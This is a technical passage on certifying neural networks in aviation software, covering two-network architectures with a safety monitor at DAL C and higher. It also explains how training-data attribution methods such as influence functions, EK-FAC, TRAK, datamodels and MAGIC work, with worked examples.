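None of this checks the model against the requirement about night and rain. If training has produced a detector of approach lights, the code will be one too, and the back-to-back test will pass. Developers can test the model against its high-level requirements, and under DO-331 they can use such tests for most of the objectives on verifying low-level requirements. But a test result is not a trace link, so the objective requiring trace links still applies.

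### A second network at Level C

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues used the system's architecture to make up for the missing link in the braking version of the sign reader. They added a second, different network and a safety monitor that compares the two. One developer built the original network, which has a 19-layer core, in MATLAB and trained it on pictures from one flight simulator. Another developer built the second, which has a 50-layer core, in Python and trained it on pictures from another simulator. The requirements also call for the two networks to run on different hardware and for different people to verify them.

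If the networks disagree about the type of sign or about where it is, the monitor marks the output as invalid. To compare positions, it takes the boxes that the networks have drawn around the sign and calculates their intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

The monitor scores the overlap between two boxes from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. Its threshold for agreement is 0.32, so two boxes of the same size can be offset by just over half their width and still count as agreeing. The researchers set the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, rather than by working out how large an error the aircraft could tolerate. A poorly fitted box may do little harm here, since the decision to brake depends mostly on the type of sign.

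With this arrangement, the researchers argue, each network needs to meet only Level D while the whole system meets Level C. They examined 23 objectives that Level C adds. By their count they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the model instead of the finished code, and justified five by the architecture. Their detailed table explicitly relies on the architecture for four:

- handing derived low-level requirements to the safety assessors;
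- tracing low-level requirements to high-level requirements;
- covering the low-level requirements with tests;
- statement coverage.

The second item is the missing link, and the second network does not supply it. The researchers argue that the link's absence does less harm because both networks would have to make the same mistake to produce a dangerous output. Their own conclusion is that a hypothetical system could attain Level C this way.

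The argument depends on how independent the mistakes are. Suppose each network is wrong on a fraction $p$ of pictures, and a fraction $\beta$ of those mistakes has a cause that both networks share. If the remaining mistakes are independent, then both are wrong together on a fraction

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With $p$ at 1% and no shared causes, this happens once in 10,000 pictures. If a tenth of the mistakes have a shared cause, it happens about once in 925. (The monitor would still catch some of these, when the two wrong answers differ.)

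One such cause is a gap in both data sets. The researchers kept the data sets apart, but both had to meet the same data requirements, which covered three airports, four kinds of weather and distances from 10 to 16 metres. Both sets could meet these requirements without a single picture of a sign more than 16 metres away, although the earlier study required the system to recognize signs at up to 75 metres. The numbers in the earlier study were arbitrary, so this example shows how separately collected data can share a gap but is not evidence about a real product.

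The same study went further than the DAL D version in linking requirements to data. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote a tool, DataTrace, that uses tags on the pictures to link each written data requirement, in both directions, with the pictures that meet it. A reviewer can go from "snowy weather" to the pictures of snow and back, and see on a chart which requirements have few pictures. The researchers checked a sample of these links.

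At DAL C, engineers would have to weigh attribution against a second network and a monitor. Attribution only helps them study an output afterwards, whereas a second network and a monitor can stop a wrong output during taxiing. But these require a second data set, a second developer and more hardware, and engineers can't tell from a disagreement which network is wrong or why.

### Above Level C

The two-network argument works at DAL C because it lowers each network to Level D, where no objective requires the missing link. If a DAL B system used two networks in the same way and each dropped one level, both would be at Level C, where an objective does require the link. Dmitriev and colleagues left the version for autonomous taxiing to future work.

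Regulators have not settled how to certify machine learning at the higher levels either. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept no machine-learning components with parts at level A or B. Agogino and colleagues list relevant evidence but leave open how much is enough for a given level of criticality.

One alternative is to limit what a network can do. The FAA-sponsored report of June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assessed run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor checks a system as it runs and a simpler backup takes over if necessary. For the runway camera, the monitor might compare the network's runway position with the one in the navigation database and reject the network's output if the two differ too much. The report covers work that ended in September 2024 and recommends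 further research on real-time monitoring.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried to build an argument for the highest design assurance level, DAL A. Their report for the FAA, which is not FAA policy, describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras feed three networks, and a flight management system compares the results. Although the example network has only 162 neurons, the researchers do not try to link its parts to requirements, because they think this is not always possible.

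Instead they use the Overarching Properties, an alternative to DO-178C's objectives that the FAA and NASA are considering. A product must have three of them:

- Intent: its specified behaviour is what people actually want.
- Correctness: it does what the specification says under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: any part that the specification doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity replaces traceability as the means of dealing with unintended functions. Since Paul and colleagues cannot identify the unneeded parts of a network, they list the ways the network could contribute to an accident and write a requirement against each. One requires the training data to include every known harmless variation of the input that can affect the output. Another requires the flight management system to announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row.

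They admit that it is hard to prove such a list complete, so a requirement will cover a fault like the reliance on approach lights only if somebody thinks of that fault. The four requirements they list don't require the three networks to differ, and three copies of one network could easily make the same mistake at once. They also leave open how to quantify a network's probability of failure.

Their figures include results for two networks given the same night tests, with all training and test pictures taken from one simulated runway. The network trained on about 45,000 night pictures had an average loss of 21.6. The other, trained on those pictures and about 134,000 taken in daylight, had an average loss of 15.7. The larger training set may have helped partly by giving the network more training steps, but the daylight pictures seem to have improved its performance at night. A tool like DataTrace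 would link the night requirement only to the night pictures.

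## How an influence function traces an output to training examples

Engineers could test whether one daylight picture affected how a network handles night by removing the picture from the training set, retraining the network and comparing the outputs. This directly measures what attribution is meant to determine, which is how an output would differ if a training example had been absent. But if one training run took an hour, testing each of the runway camera's 80,000 training pictures in turn would take about nine years.

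An influence function uses the finished network to estimate how an output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without training the network again. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of methods that are not easily distorted by a few unusual observations. In the 1970s the statisticians Hampel, Jaeckel and Cook worked out how changing the weight of one observation would affect a result. Their field used small examples, such as a well-known 1980 study by Cook and Weisberg with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the method to image classifiers with thousands of parameters and revived interest in it.

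### From a missing example to a formula

An example is either in the training set or out of it, so there is no gradual change to which calculus could apply. Koh and Liang get around this by letting one example count slightly more or less than the others. Write $\theta$ for all the network's weights together. Training looks for the values $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ examples:

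$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now let one example, $z$, count for a little extra, $\epsilon$. Training then minimises

$$R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta)$$

and ends at slightly different weights, $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is $-1/n$, the extra term cancels the example's own share of the average, which is the same as removing it.

At the lowest point of a smooth loss the gradient is zero, so

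$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

This is true for every small $\epsilon$, so the left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ varies. Differentiating it with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

$$H\, \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Each entry gives how fast the slope of the average loss along one weight changes as another weight moves, so the whole table describes the loss's curvature. Solving for the change in the weights gives

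$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The remaining step goes from the weights to an output. Let $f$ be the output in question, such as the horizontal position of one runway corner in the picture from Bergen. The chain rule multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of $f$, and removal multiplies it by $-1/n$. The two minus signs cancel:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

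The result is only an estimate because the method assumes the initial rate of change stays constant until the example is fully removed.

### What each factor does

The factor on the right is the example's gradient, the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. Training on the example moved the weights the opposite way, so without the example they would shift in the gradient's direction. The gradient is large if the network fits the example badly and zero if it fits perfectly, so mislabelled and ambiguous pictures tend to have a lot of influence.

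The inverse Hessian determines how far the weights move. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If moving the weights in some direction would raise the loss on thousands of other pictures, the curvature in that direction is high and the weights hardly move. If few other pictures depend on that direction, the weights move a long way. In a training set where nearly every rainy night picture shows bright approach lights, a single picture with dim lights could therefore have an unusually large influence.

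The query gradient, on the left, shows how the output responds to each weight. It picks out the part of the drift that affects this output. A training picture could shift some weights considerably without moving the corner in Bergen, if that output barely depends on those weights.

A positive result means that removing the example would raise the output. For a corner's position, this only means a shift to the right. If $f$ is the loss on a test picture, it means that the network would do worse on that picture without the example, so the example was helpful. Many papers instead give the effect of increasing the example's weight, which reverses the sign. For instance, in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a positive influence on the test loss marks a harmful example. Anyone including such scores in a certification record would have to state which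 convention they used.

Influence is different from resemblance. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the influence calculation for one test picture of a 7, every 7 in the training set appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, but the full formula showed that many of the 7s were harmful. In another test, with dogs and fish, some of the training pictures that most helped a network recognise a fish were of dogs.

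Attribution could therefore connect a night-time output to daylight pictures, but a reviewer could not confirm the connection by looking at the dog and the fish.

### A model with three points

Anyone can check the formula by hand on a model with a single weight, such as $y = \theta x$. Least squares fits this model to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) by minimising the sum of the squared errors. The best slope is the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, or 23/14, so the model's output at $x = 4$ is 6.57.

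Removing the third point leaves two that lie exactly on a line of slope 1, so the output at $x = 4$ falls to 4, a true change of −2.57.

Using the sum of the losses instead of the average simplifies the estimate by removing the $1/n$. The fitted line reaches 4.93 at $x = 3$, which leaves an error of 1.07, so the third point's gradient is −2 × 3 × 1.07 = −6.43. The curvature is 2 × 14 = 28. The query gradient is 4, because a small increase in the slope raises the output at $x = 4$ by four times that amount. The estimate is therefore 4 × (−6.43) / 28 = −0.92, which has the right sign but is little more than a third of the true change.

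| Point removed | Leverage | True change in output | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | +0.198 | +0.184 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | +1.029 | +0.735 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | −2.571 | −0.918 |

The error comes from the curvature. The third point contributes 18 of the total 28, and removing the point removes that contribution. Dividing by the remaining 10 gives 4 × (−6.43) / 10 = −2.57, which is exactly right.

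The share of the curvature that a point supplies is its leverage, here its $x^2$ divided by the sum of all three. Leverage depends on how extreme the point's input is compared with the others, whatever its label. It also measures how much a point controls the model's output at its own position: raising the third label by 1 would raise the fitted line at $x = 3$ by 9/14. In this model

$$\text{estimate} = \text{true change} \times (1 - \text{leverage})$$

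Leverages in a linear model add up to the number of weights. With ten weights and 10,000 examples, they average 0.001, and the error is usually negligible. The error is largest for rare and extreme examples, such as the only picture of a runway at night in snow, which may be the ones an investigator needs. It can also rank examples in the wrong order. An example with a true effect of 2 and a leverage of 0.9 gets an estimate of 0.2, while one with a true effect of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.1 gets 0.45.

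Recalculating the curvature without the removed example is a version of a Newton step. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, show that this step gives the exact weights when the loss is quadratic, as it is here. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, use the same idea to correct influence estimates in logistic regression, where a weighted sum of the inputs determines a probability. They divide each estimate by one minus a generalised leverage. On five data sets of pictures, emails and sounds, the corrected estimates closely matched the results of retraining, while the ordinary ones were typically too small. When they added a picture of a car labelled as a truck to one training set, the ordinary estimate understated how much that picture had changed the model.

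A deep network has no such exact rule because the curvature of its loss changes as the weights move, and retraining may produce a different set of weights. Rubinstein and Hopkins can extend their definition to deep networks, but their proof covers only convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere.

The effect of a wrong label is easier to estimate than that of a missing example, at least in the regression. Koh and Liang give a version of the formula for changing an example. Correcting the third label from 6 to 3 changes the output by −2.57. The estimate is also −2.57, because the curvature depends only on the inputs, which stay the same. In a network, correcting a label can still move the weights far enough to change the curvature.

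### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that training has reached it, and that removing the example is a small change. The regression meets the first two assumptions exactly.

Deep networks have many equally good solutions. For example, two neurons in the same layer can swap all their weights, and the network will give the same outputs. A network with more weights than examples usually has other ways to fit the data too, and which one training finds depends on the random starting weights. If the loss is flat in some direction, the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that, in that case, there is no unique response to removing an example.

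This also makes it unclear whether a perfectly fitted example influenced the model. In the regression, removing a point that lies exactly on the line changes nothing, and the formula correctly gives zero. A large network may fit nearly every training picture almost perfectly, so almost all the gradients are close to zero. Yet if some of those pictures had been missing from the start, the network might have failed on them and on others like them.

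Training usually stops before the loss reaches a local minimum. The average gradient is then not quite zero, so the derivation starts from an equation that doesn't hold. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, and along those the formula moves the weights the wrong way.

The third assumption often holds for a single picture out of 80,000. It is much less likely to hold for a few thousand pictures at once, or for a single picture with high leverage.

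This removes the guarantee that the estimates are right, though they may still be. *MAGIC* (2025), which proposes a more exact method, says that the usual approximations have no correctness guarantee for non-convex models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' inner workings, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

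### Damping

The usual repair for missing or negative curvature is damping, which adds a small positive number, $\lambda$, to the curvature in every direction:

$$H \;\rightarrow\; H + \lambda I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.01. A flat direction, where the formula would have divided by zero, now has a curvature of 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 0.0001 would have multiplied the example's gradient by 10,000, and now multiplies it by 99. A direction with a curvature of 10 barely changes.

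Koh and Liang used this value for a small image network that had not finished training. They compared the estimates with the effect of removing training images and continuing training from the existing weights, and found a correlation of 0.86.

Damping works only if $\lambda$ exceeds the steepest downward curvature. Many researchers therefore also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which combines the network's first derivatives with the loss's curvature with respect to the outputs. This matrix has no negative curvature for common losses such as squared error, so damping with any positive $\lambda$ makes it invertible.

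In the regression, a $\lambda$ of 28 would halve every estimate but leave the order of the examples unchanged, because there is only one weight. With millions of weights, damping shrinks some directions much more than others and can change which examples rank highest. An applicant who submitted attribution scores would therefore have to justify the choice of $\lambda$.

### The question the estimate answers

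Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why estimates for networks disagree with retraining. They separated the disagreement into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the original starting weights, while the estimate starts from the finished ones.
- Damping keeps the weights close to their finished values.
- Retraining an unfinished network partly shows the effect of training for longer.
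- The estimate extends a straight line where the true response curves.
- Computers only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

The last two are errors in the ordinary sense, and they were small in most of the networks. The first three accounted for most of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimate answers a different question from "what if the example had been absent?" and does so fairly accurately.

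They call that answer the proximal Bregman response function. For a network trained on squared error, it is the set of weights that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| \hat y_i(\theta) - \hat y_i(\theta_s) \big\|^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\, \|\theta - \theta_s\|^2$$

where $\theta_s$ are the finished weights and $\hat y_i$ is the network's output for training picture $i$. The first term keeps the outputs on the training pictures close to what they were. The middle term rewards a worse fit to the example in question, and the last keeps the weights near their finished values.

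Retraining without the picture from Bergen shows where the network would have put the runway corner if it had never seen that picture. The estimate is closer to where the corner would go if engineers adjusted the finished network to fit that picture worse and otherwise changed it as little as possible. Both methods give −2.57 in the three-point regression without damping, but their results can differ greatly in a network.

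Bae and colleagues tested this by removing 20 random examples, one at a time, from several networks' training sets. For a small network that read handwritten digits, the estimated changes in test loss had a correlation of −0.55 with the changes from retraining from the start, 0.22 with those from retraining from the finished weights, and 0.98 with the new quantity. For a 20-layer image network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. The low correlations are imprecise because there were so few removals, but the gap is wide for all five networks they compared. The agreement with the new quantity shows mainly that the calculation works, and whether that quantity is useful depends on what somebody wants to know.

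They argue that it is enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and can even be better than retraining, because the effect of longer training only gets in the way when someone is interested in one example. *Steering by Influence* (2026) later adopted their interpretation, describing the damped Gauss-Newton estimate as an exact influence on this other quantity.

The estimate may well be enough for an engineer looking for bad labels. But an accident investigator usually wants to know what caused a failure. To say that the network would have found the runway if it had been trained without certain pictures is to make a claim about retraining, and a record that presented the estimate as proof of that claim would be wrong about what the calculation shows.

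*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defends influence functions in a way that stays closer to the original question. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which calculates how a small change in one example's importance would have shifted the model's weights at each step of a training run. The paper proves that, over a long enough run, the result approaches the influence function's answer, except for any shift along flat directions of the loss. The proof holds even if the loss has many lowest points, provided that the run settles at one of them with shrinking steps and the example does not push the weights along flat directions.

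Their test on a small regression network supported the proof, with a correlation of about 90% late in training. A network whose training stops early may not meet the conditions. Engineers could then use unrolled differentiation itself, which takes more computation but, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes, does not rely on convergence.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also think that comparisons with retraining have been unfair. Training the same network twice on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of pictures, produces two different networks. Removing one picture changes the range of likely results so slightly that detecting the change may take many runs. A low correlation may therefore come from noise in the retraining rather than a fault in the estimate. This is a good reason to average over many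 runs when testing a method. Averaging is less helpful after an accident, because the aircraft carried one particular network, and an average over all the networks that training could have produced might not describe it.

### Why group effects don't simply add up

A fault in training data often involves many examples together. Removing one picture with bright approach lights, for example, would have left thousands of others like it.

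The influence estimate for a group of training examples is, by construction, the sum of the estimates for its members, but the true effects of removing examples don't add up this way. Suppose the regression had two copies of the point (3, 6), much as a video has nearly identical frames. Removing one copy would change the output at $x = 4$ by −0.56, because the other copy still pulls the line toward that point. Removing both would change it by −3.13, well over twice as much. The estimates are −0.34 for one copy and −0.68 for both, so the estimate for the pair is about a fifth of the true effect.

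Adding the estimates can also give the absurd result that removing all the data would change nothing. At the lowest point of the loss all the gradients cancel, so the three estimates in the table, +0.184, +0.735 and −0.918, add up to zero apart from rounding.

Koh and colleagues tested how well influence functions estimate the effect of removing groups of training examples. They trained logistic regression models on five real data sets and built 1,700 groups for each data set, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Many groups consisted of similar examples, which should make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. The estimates were often much too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

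The researchers could not fully explain this success. They proved that estimates and true effects must agree to some extent in a few special cases, such as when a group consists of copies of one example. They also constructed artificial data on which a group's estimated effect had the opposite sign to the estimate from a Newton step, which was otherwise close to the true effect. A good ranking on one data set therefore doesn't guarantee a good ranking on another.

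They also studied naturally occurring groups, sorting about 390,000 sentence pairs by the paid worker who had written them. The most prolific worker had contributed 35,000 examples, but they estimated that these made the model worse overall, and retraining without them confirmed it. An aviation team could likewise estimate the effect of annotator 7's examples in the runway camera's records, or of all the pictures from one airport.

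These findings are for logistic regression, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the same holds for neural networks. Bae and colleagues later found, in a small network trained to recognize digits, that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the training set. The difference between retraining from the finished weights and retraining from scratch also grew.

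The scores also don't show which pictures belong together. If 3,000 pictures with bright approach lights each had a tiny influence on the failed approach in Bergen, none might appear near the top of a ranked list. To add up their scores, an investigator would first have to suspect the lights or group the pictures by something in the records, such as the airport. Attribution would then depend on the data traceability that EASA already asks for.

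## How attribution is computed for large networks

An influence estimate combines the gradient of an output, the gradient of the loss on a training example, and the inverse Hessian. The gradients take little compute, since a training run already computes millions of them. Methods for large networks differ mainly in how they approximate or avoid the inverse Hessian, which is the hardest part to compute.

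If the runway camera's network has 5 million weights, its Hessian has 25 trillion entries. At four bytes each, the entries take up 100 terabytes, which is the combined memory of 2,500 graphics processors with 40 gigabytes each. The Hessian of a network with 10,000 weights takes up only 400 megabytes, and an engineer could invert it on a laptop.

Fortunately, the formula needs only the product of the inverse with the output's gradient, and a computer can reach that product by repetition. To divide a number $v$ by a curvature $c$, it starts with $r = v$, repeatedly replaces $r$ with

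$$v + (1 - \alpha c)\, r$$

and multiplies the final $r$ by $\alpha$. With $v = 1$, $c = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $r$ goes from 1 to 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18 and approaches 2.5. A tenth of that is 0.25, which is 1 divided by 4. The same procedure works with a gradient in place of $v$ and the damped Hessian in place of $c$, because software can multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers without writing out the whole table.

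$\alpha$ has to be small enough for the direction with the highest curvature, which makes progress slow in directions with low curvature. If the highest curvature is 10, $\alpha$ can be at most 0.1. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, each repetition then removes only a thousandth of the remaining error, so reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes about 4,600 repetitions. Each repetition takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the procedure starts again for every new output.

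*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reports a timing for this on a nine-layer network that sorts the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, into ten classes. The timing works out to about two minutes per test photograph. It covers only the weights of the last layer, because with more layers the procedure either diverged or ran out of memory.

### Splitting the curvature into small tables

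EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is easy to invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues used it to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion weights, when the previous record was 300 million. EK-FAC needs the final weights, the training examples and the output in question.

It starts by treating the layers as independent, which leaves one block of curvature per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block would still have a trillion entries. But the gradient for a single weight is the product of two numbers: the value that came in through that weight, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the sum that the weight feeds. If those two are statistically independent, the block splits into two small tables:

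$$G \approx A \otimes S$$

Here $A$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$ describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The curvature that links two weights is one entry of $A$ multiplied by one entry of $S$. Each matrix has a million entries, and inverting both takes about 2 billion operations, compared with a billion billion for the full block.

It is a strong assumption that the values coming in and the errors going out are independent, since a bright light in a picture affects both. EK-FAC therefore uses the two tables only to find a set of directions, then measures the curvature along each direction separately. Damping is easy to include because it only adds $\lambda$ to each measurement. The extra tables for a layer like this one take about three times as much memory as its weights.

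Engineers do all this once per network. Each output then needs a few matrix multiplications and a product with every training gradient, which gives a score for every training example. Engineers can also break these scores down by layer. Image networks are harder to handle because they usually apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so each weight's gradient is a sum over many positions. Researchers extended the method to such layers in 2016 by making further assumptions.

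For a language model, most of the computation then goes into the training gradients. Computing them for all the training text would take as much computation as the original training, and repeating this for each output would multiply that. Grosse and colleagues compressed the gradients of hundreds of outputs so that they could use one pass over the text for all of them. This is hardly a problem for the runway camera, because one pass over 80,000 pictures is a small fraction of the dozens made during training.

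### Adding up gradient products

TracIn, a method from 2020, leaves out the Hessian altogether. It needs some checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and the step size at each. For each checkpoint it multiplies the query's gradient by the training example's gradient, and it adds up the results:

$$\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_{\text{query}}, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

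The dot product of a training example's gradient and a query's gradient, multiplied by the step size, estimates how much a training step on that example reduces the query's loss. Suppose a network has two weights, the query's gradient is (3, 1), and the training example's is (2, −4). Their dot product is 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2, so a step of size 0.05 on the training example lowers the query's loss by about 0.1. If the dot product were negative, the step would raise the query's loss.

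TracIn is simple, and the compute it needs grows with the number of checkpoints. But its score for a training example reflects the example's immediate effect, whether or not that effect lasted until the end of training.

### Compressing the gradients

TRAK keeps a form of curvature but makes the gradients much shorter first. Park and colleagues developed it for classifiers, in five steps:

1. Replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its final weights. Each example's gradient now plays the part that $x$ played in the three-point regression.
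2. Multiply each gradient by a table of random numbers, which turns 5 million numbers into perhaps 4,000. Products between gradients stay roughly the same, and the formula depends only on those.
3. Apply a formula for leaving one example out of a logistic regression.
4. Do the same for several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and average.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those that would cross it to zero.

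The formula in the third step is

$$\phi^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\, \Phi^{\top} Q$$

where $\phi$ is the compressed gradient of the query, $\Phi$ has one row for each training example, and $Q$ shows how badly the network fits each example. It contains the same three factors as an influence function, but the table to invert now has 16 million entries instead of 25 trillion. Storage for the runway camera's training gradients would fall from 1.6 terabytes to 1.3 gigabytes.

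The full regression formula also divides each score by a term containing the example's leverage. Park and colleagues dropped this term because it made little difference in their tests. They note that it may help in tasks other than classification, and locating runway corners is one such task.

TRAK's scores are averages over several networks, so they may not describe the network on the aircraft. A variant that uses several checkpoints from that network takes less compute and would suit an accident investigator better.

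TRAK also scores a group by adding up its members' scores, which overcounts near-duplicates such as consecutive video frames. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, use similar compressed gradients to select a set of examples together. They measure how much more uncertain the prediction would be without the whole set, so a second copy of a frame adds little. For a task like the runway camera's, however, the measure depends on the pictures and not on their labels, so it would not detect a corner that an annotator had marked in the wrong place.

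### Learning the effects from many retrained networks

Datamodels need neither gradients nor curvature. Engineers train thousands of networks, each on a random half of the training set, and record the output in question from every one. They then fit a regression that predicts the output from a list of which examples were present:

$$\text{output} \approx \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{subset}} \beta_i$$

The number $\beta_i$ is the score of example $i$. If the networks trained on a certain picture place a runway corner at pixel 412.3 on average, and the others place it at 411.9, that picture's score is about 0.4. A penalty on the size of the scores pushes most of them to zero, since there are far more examples than the experiment could measure separately.

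Datamodel scores come from actual retraining, and the trained networks can be reused to attribute any number of outputs, so Park and colleagues describe datamodels as an "oracle" for attribution. However, the method needs many networks, up to 300,000 in their experiments on CIFAR-10. Like TRAK, it describes an average over many networks.

### Following an effect through the training run

Unrolling follows what one training step did through all the steps after it. In the network with a single weight from the explanation of training, the step size was 0.05 and the curvature was 8. If an example nudges that weight by 0.1, the next step multiplies the nudge by 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.6, and after ten steps only 0.0006 is left. In a direction without curvature the factor is 1, and the nudge remains until the end. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*,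 give the general formula for the effect of removing an example from step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps:

$$\eta_s\, \nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top} \left[ \prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

The bracket contains one such factor for every later step, and TracIn has no equivalent term. If the network sees an example several times, the example's total effect is the sum of its effects from each time.

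Several methods, including SOURCE (2024), approximate this product to save computation. Most assume the simple training rule described earlier, but developers today more often use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW whose computation also grows in proportion to the length of training. Its results matched retraining more closely in all four settings they tested, but its error still grew with the step size and the number of steps left to run.

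In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom calculate exactly how the output responds to a small change in each example's importance. Their method works backwards from the finished network one training step at a time, finding the contribution of each example in that step's batch. This requires the network's state at every step, and storing all those states would take too much memory for a large model. The underlying algorithm, REPLAY, keeps only a few checkpoints and reruns the training steps between them to recover the other states, as *GUILD* (2026) describes. *GUILD* uses MAGIC to find which recorded demonstrations help a model that learns by imitation, a task closer to flight control than classifying photographs is.

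For a training run of $T$ steps, REPLAY takes about $T + T \log T$ steps. With 10,000 steps and a base-2 logarithm, that is about 14 times as many steps as the original training. A small network can avoid most of this computation by saving every state to disk. Each state of the runway camera's network, including AdamW's averages, takes up about 60 megabytes, so all 10,000 would fit in about 600 gigabytes.

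MAGIC fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so its results describe one particular network. To use it, developers must be able to repeat the training run exactly. In its guidance, EASA already asks for evidence that training is reproducible, but developers would also have to archive the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Training must also be smooth, meaning that counting an example 2% more has about twice the effect of counting it 1% more. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth, but developers can often find a similar one that is. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe. An applicant would therefore have to choose a suitable recipe before training the network to be used in flight, and could not count on MAGIC to give valid scores for a network already trained another way.

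MAGIC normally needs a separate backward run for each output. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of runs by sending a weighted mixture of many outputs through each one. They choose a few mixtures that cover most of the variation and use them to estimate the scores for each output. This makes the scores approximate again, but a team could study a thousand test pictures in fewer than a thousand runs.

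### Recording gradients during training

Tools such as TRAK and EK-FAC make an extra pass over the training set to recompute gradients that training had already produced and discarded. Traceprop, described in a September preprint by an independent researcher (Nautiyal, 2026), instead saves a compressed version of those gradients during training.

A training example's gradient in a layer is computed from the layer's inputs and the gradients passed back to it. Traceprop multiplies each of these by a small random matrix before combining them. If each is reduced to eight numbers, the layer's gradient shrinks to 64. Traceprop also builds up small curvature matrices, like those of EK-FAC, from the same quantities. To attribute an output, it compares the output's compressed gradient with the stored ones and uses these matrices to correct for curvature.

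According to Nautiyal, In-Run Data Shapley, an alternative method that also works during training, needs the test examples in advance or must replay training from saved checkpoints. This matters after an accident, because the question of which training data contributed arises long after training.

Nautiyal measured how much training time attribution added on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. The test used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Traceprop added 2.6% to the training time, and the best set-up of LogIX, an existing tool, added 10.7%. On a model with 6.9 billion weights, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX added 27.0%. Nautiyal couldn't explain why the overhead grew.

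The feature closest to traceability is that Traceprop stores each gradient with its source file. Its audit report lists the file, the rows, the processing operations and a fingerprint of the model. For the runway camera, such a record might look like this, with an invented score:

```
query        missed runway, Bergen, frame 8,112
model        runway network v4.2
score        +0.031
source       test flight 12, nose camera, frame 30,415
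operations   crop v1.3, merge v1.3, rescale v2.0
```

This connects attribution with the data traceability that EASA asks for. The earlier record for this training picture ended with the model and its whole training set. This one adds a link from one output to one picture. Nautiyal designed the report for the EU AI Act and does not discuss aviation.

The evidence for the combination is limited. Nautiyal measured the overhead using a recorder for LoRA. For other models, a general recorder tracks the source files but stores only the average gradient of each batch, so its record might point to 128 pictures instead of one. The tests that added up scores by source used tables of loans, criminal records and bank marketing, not images.

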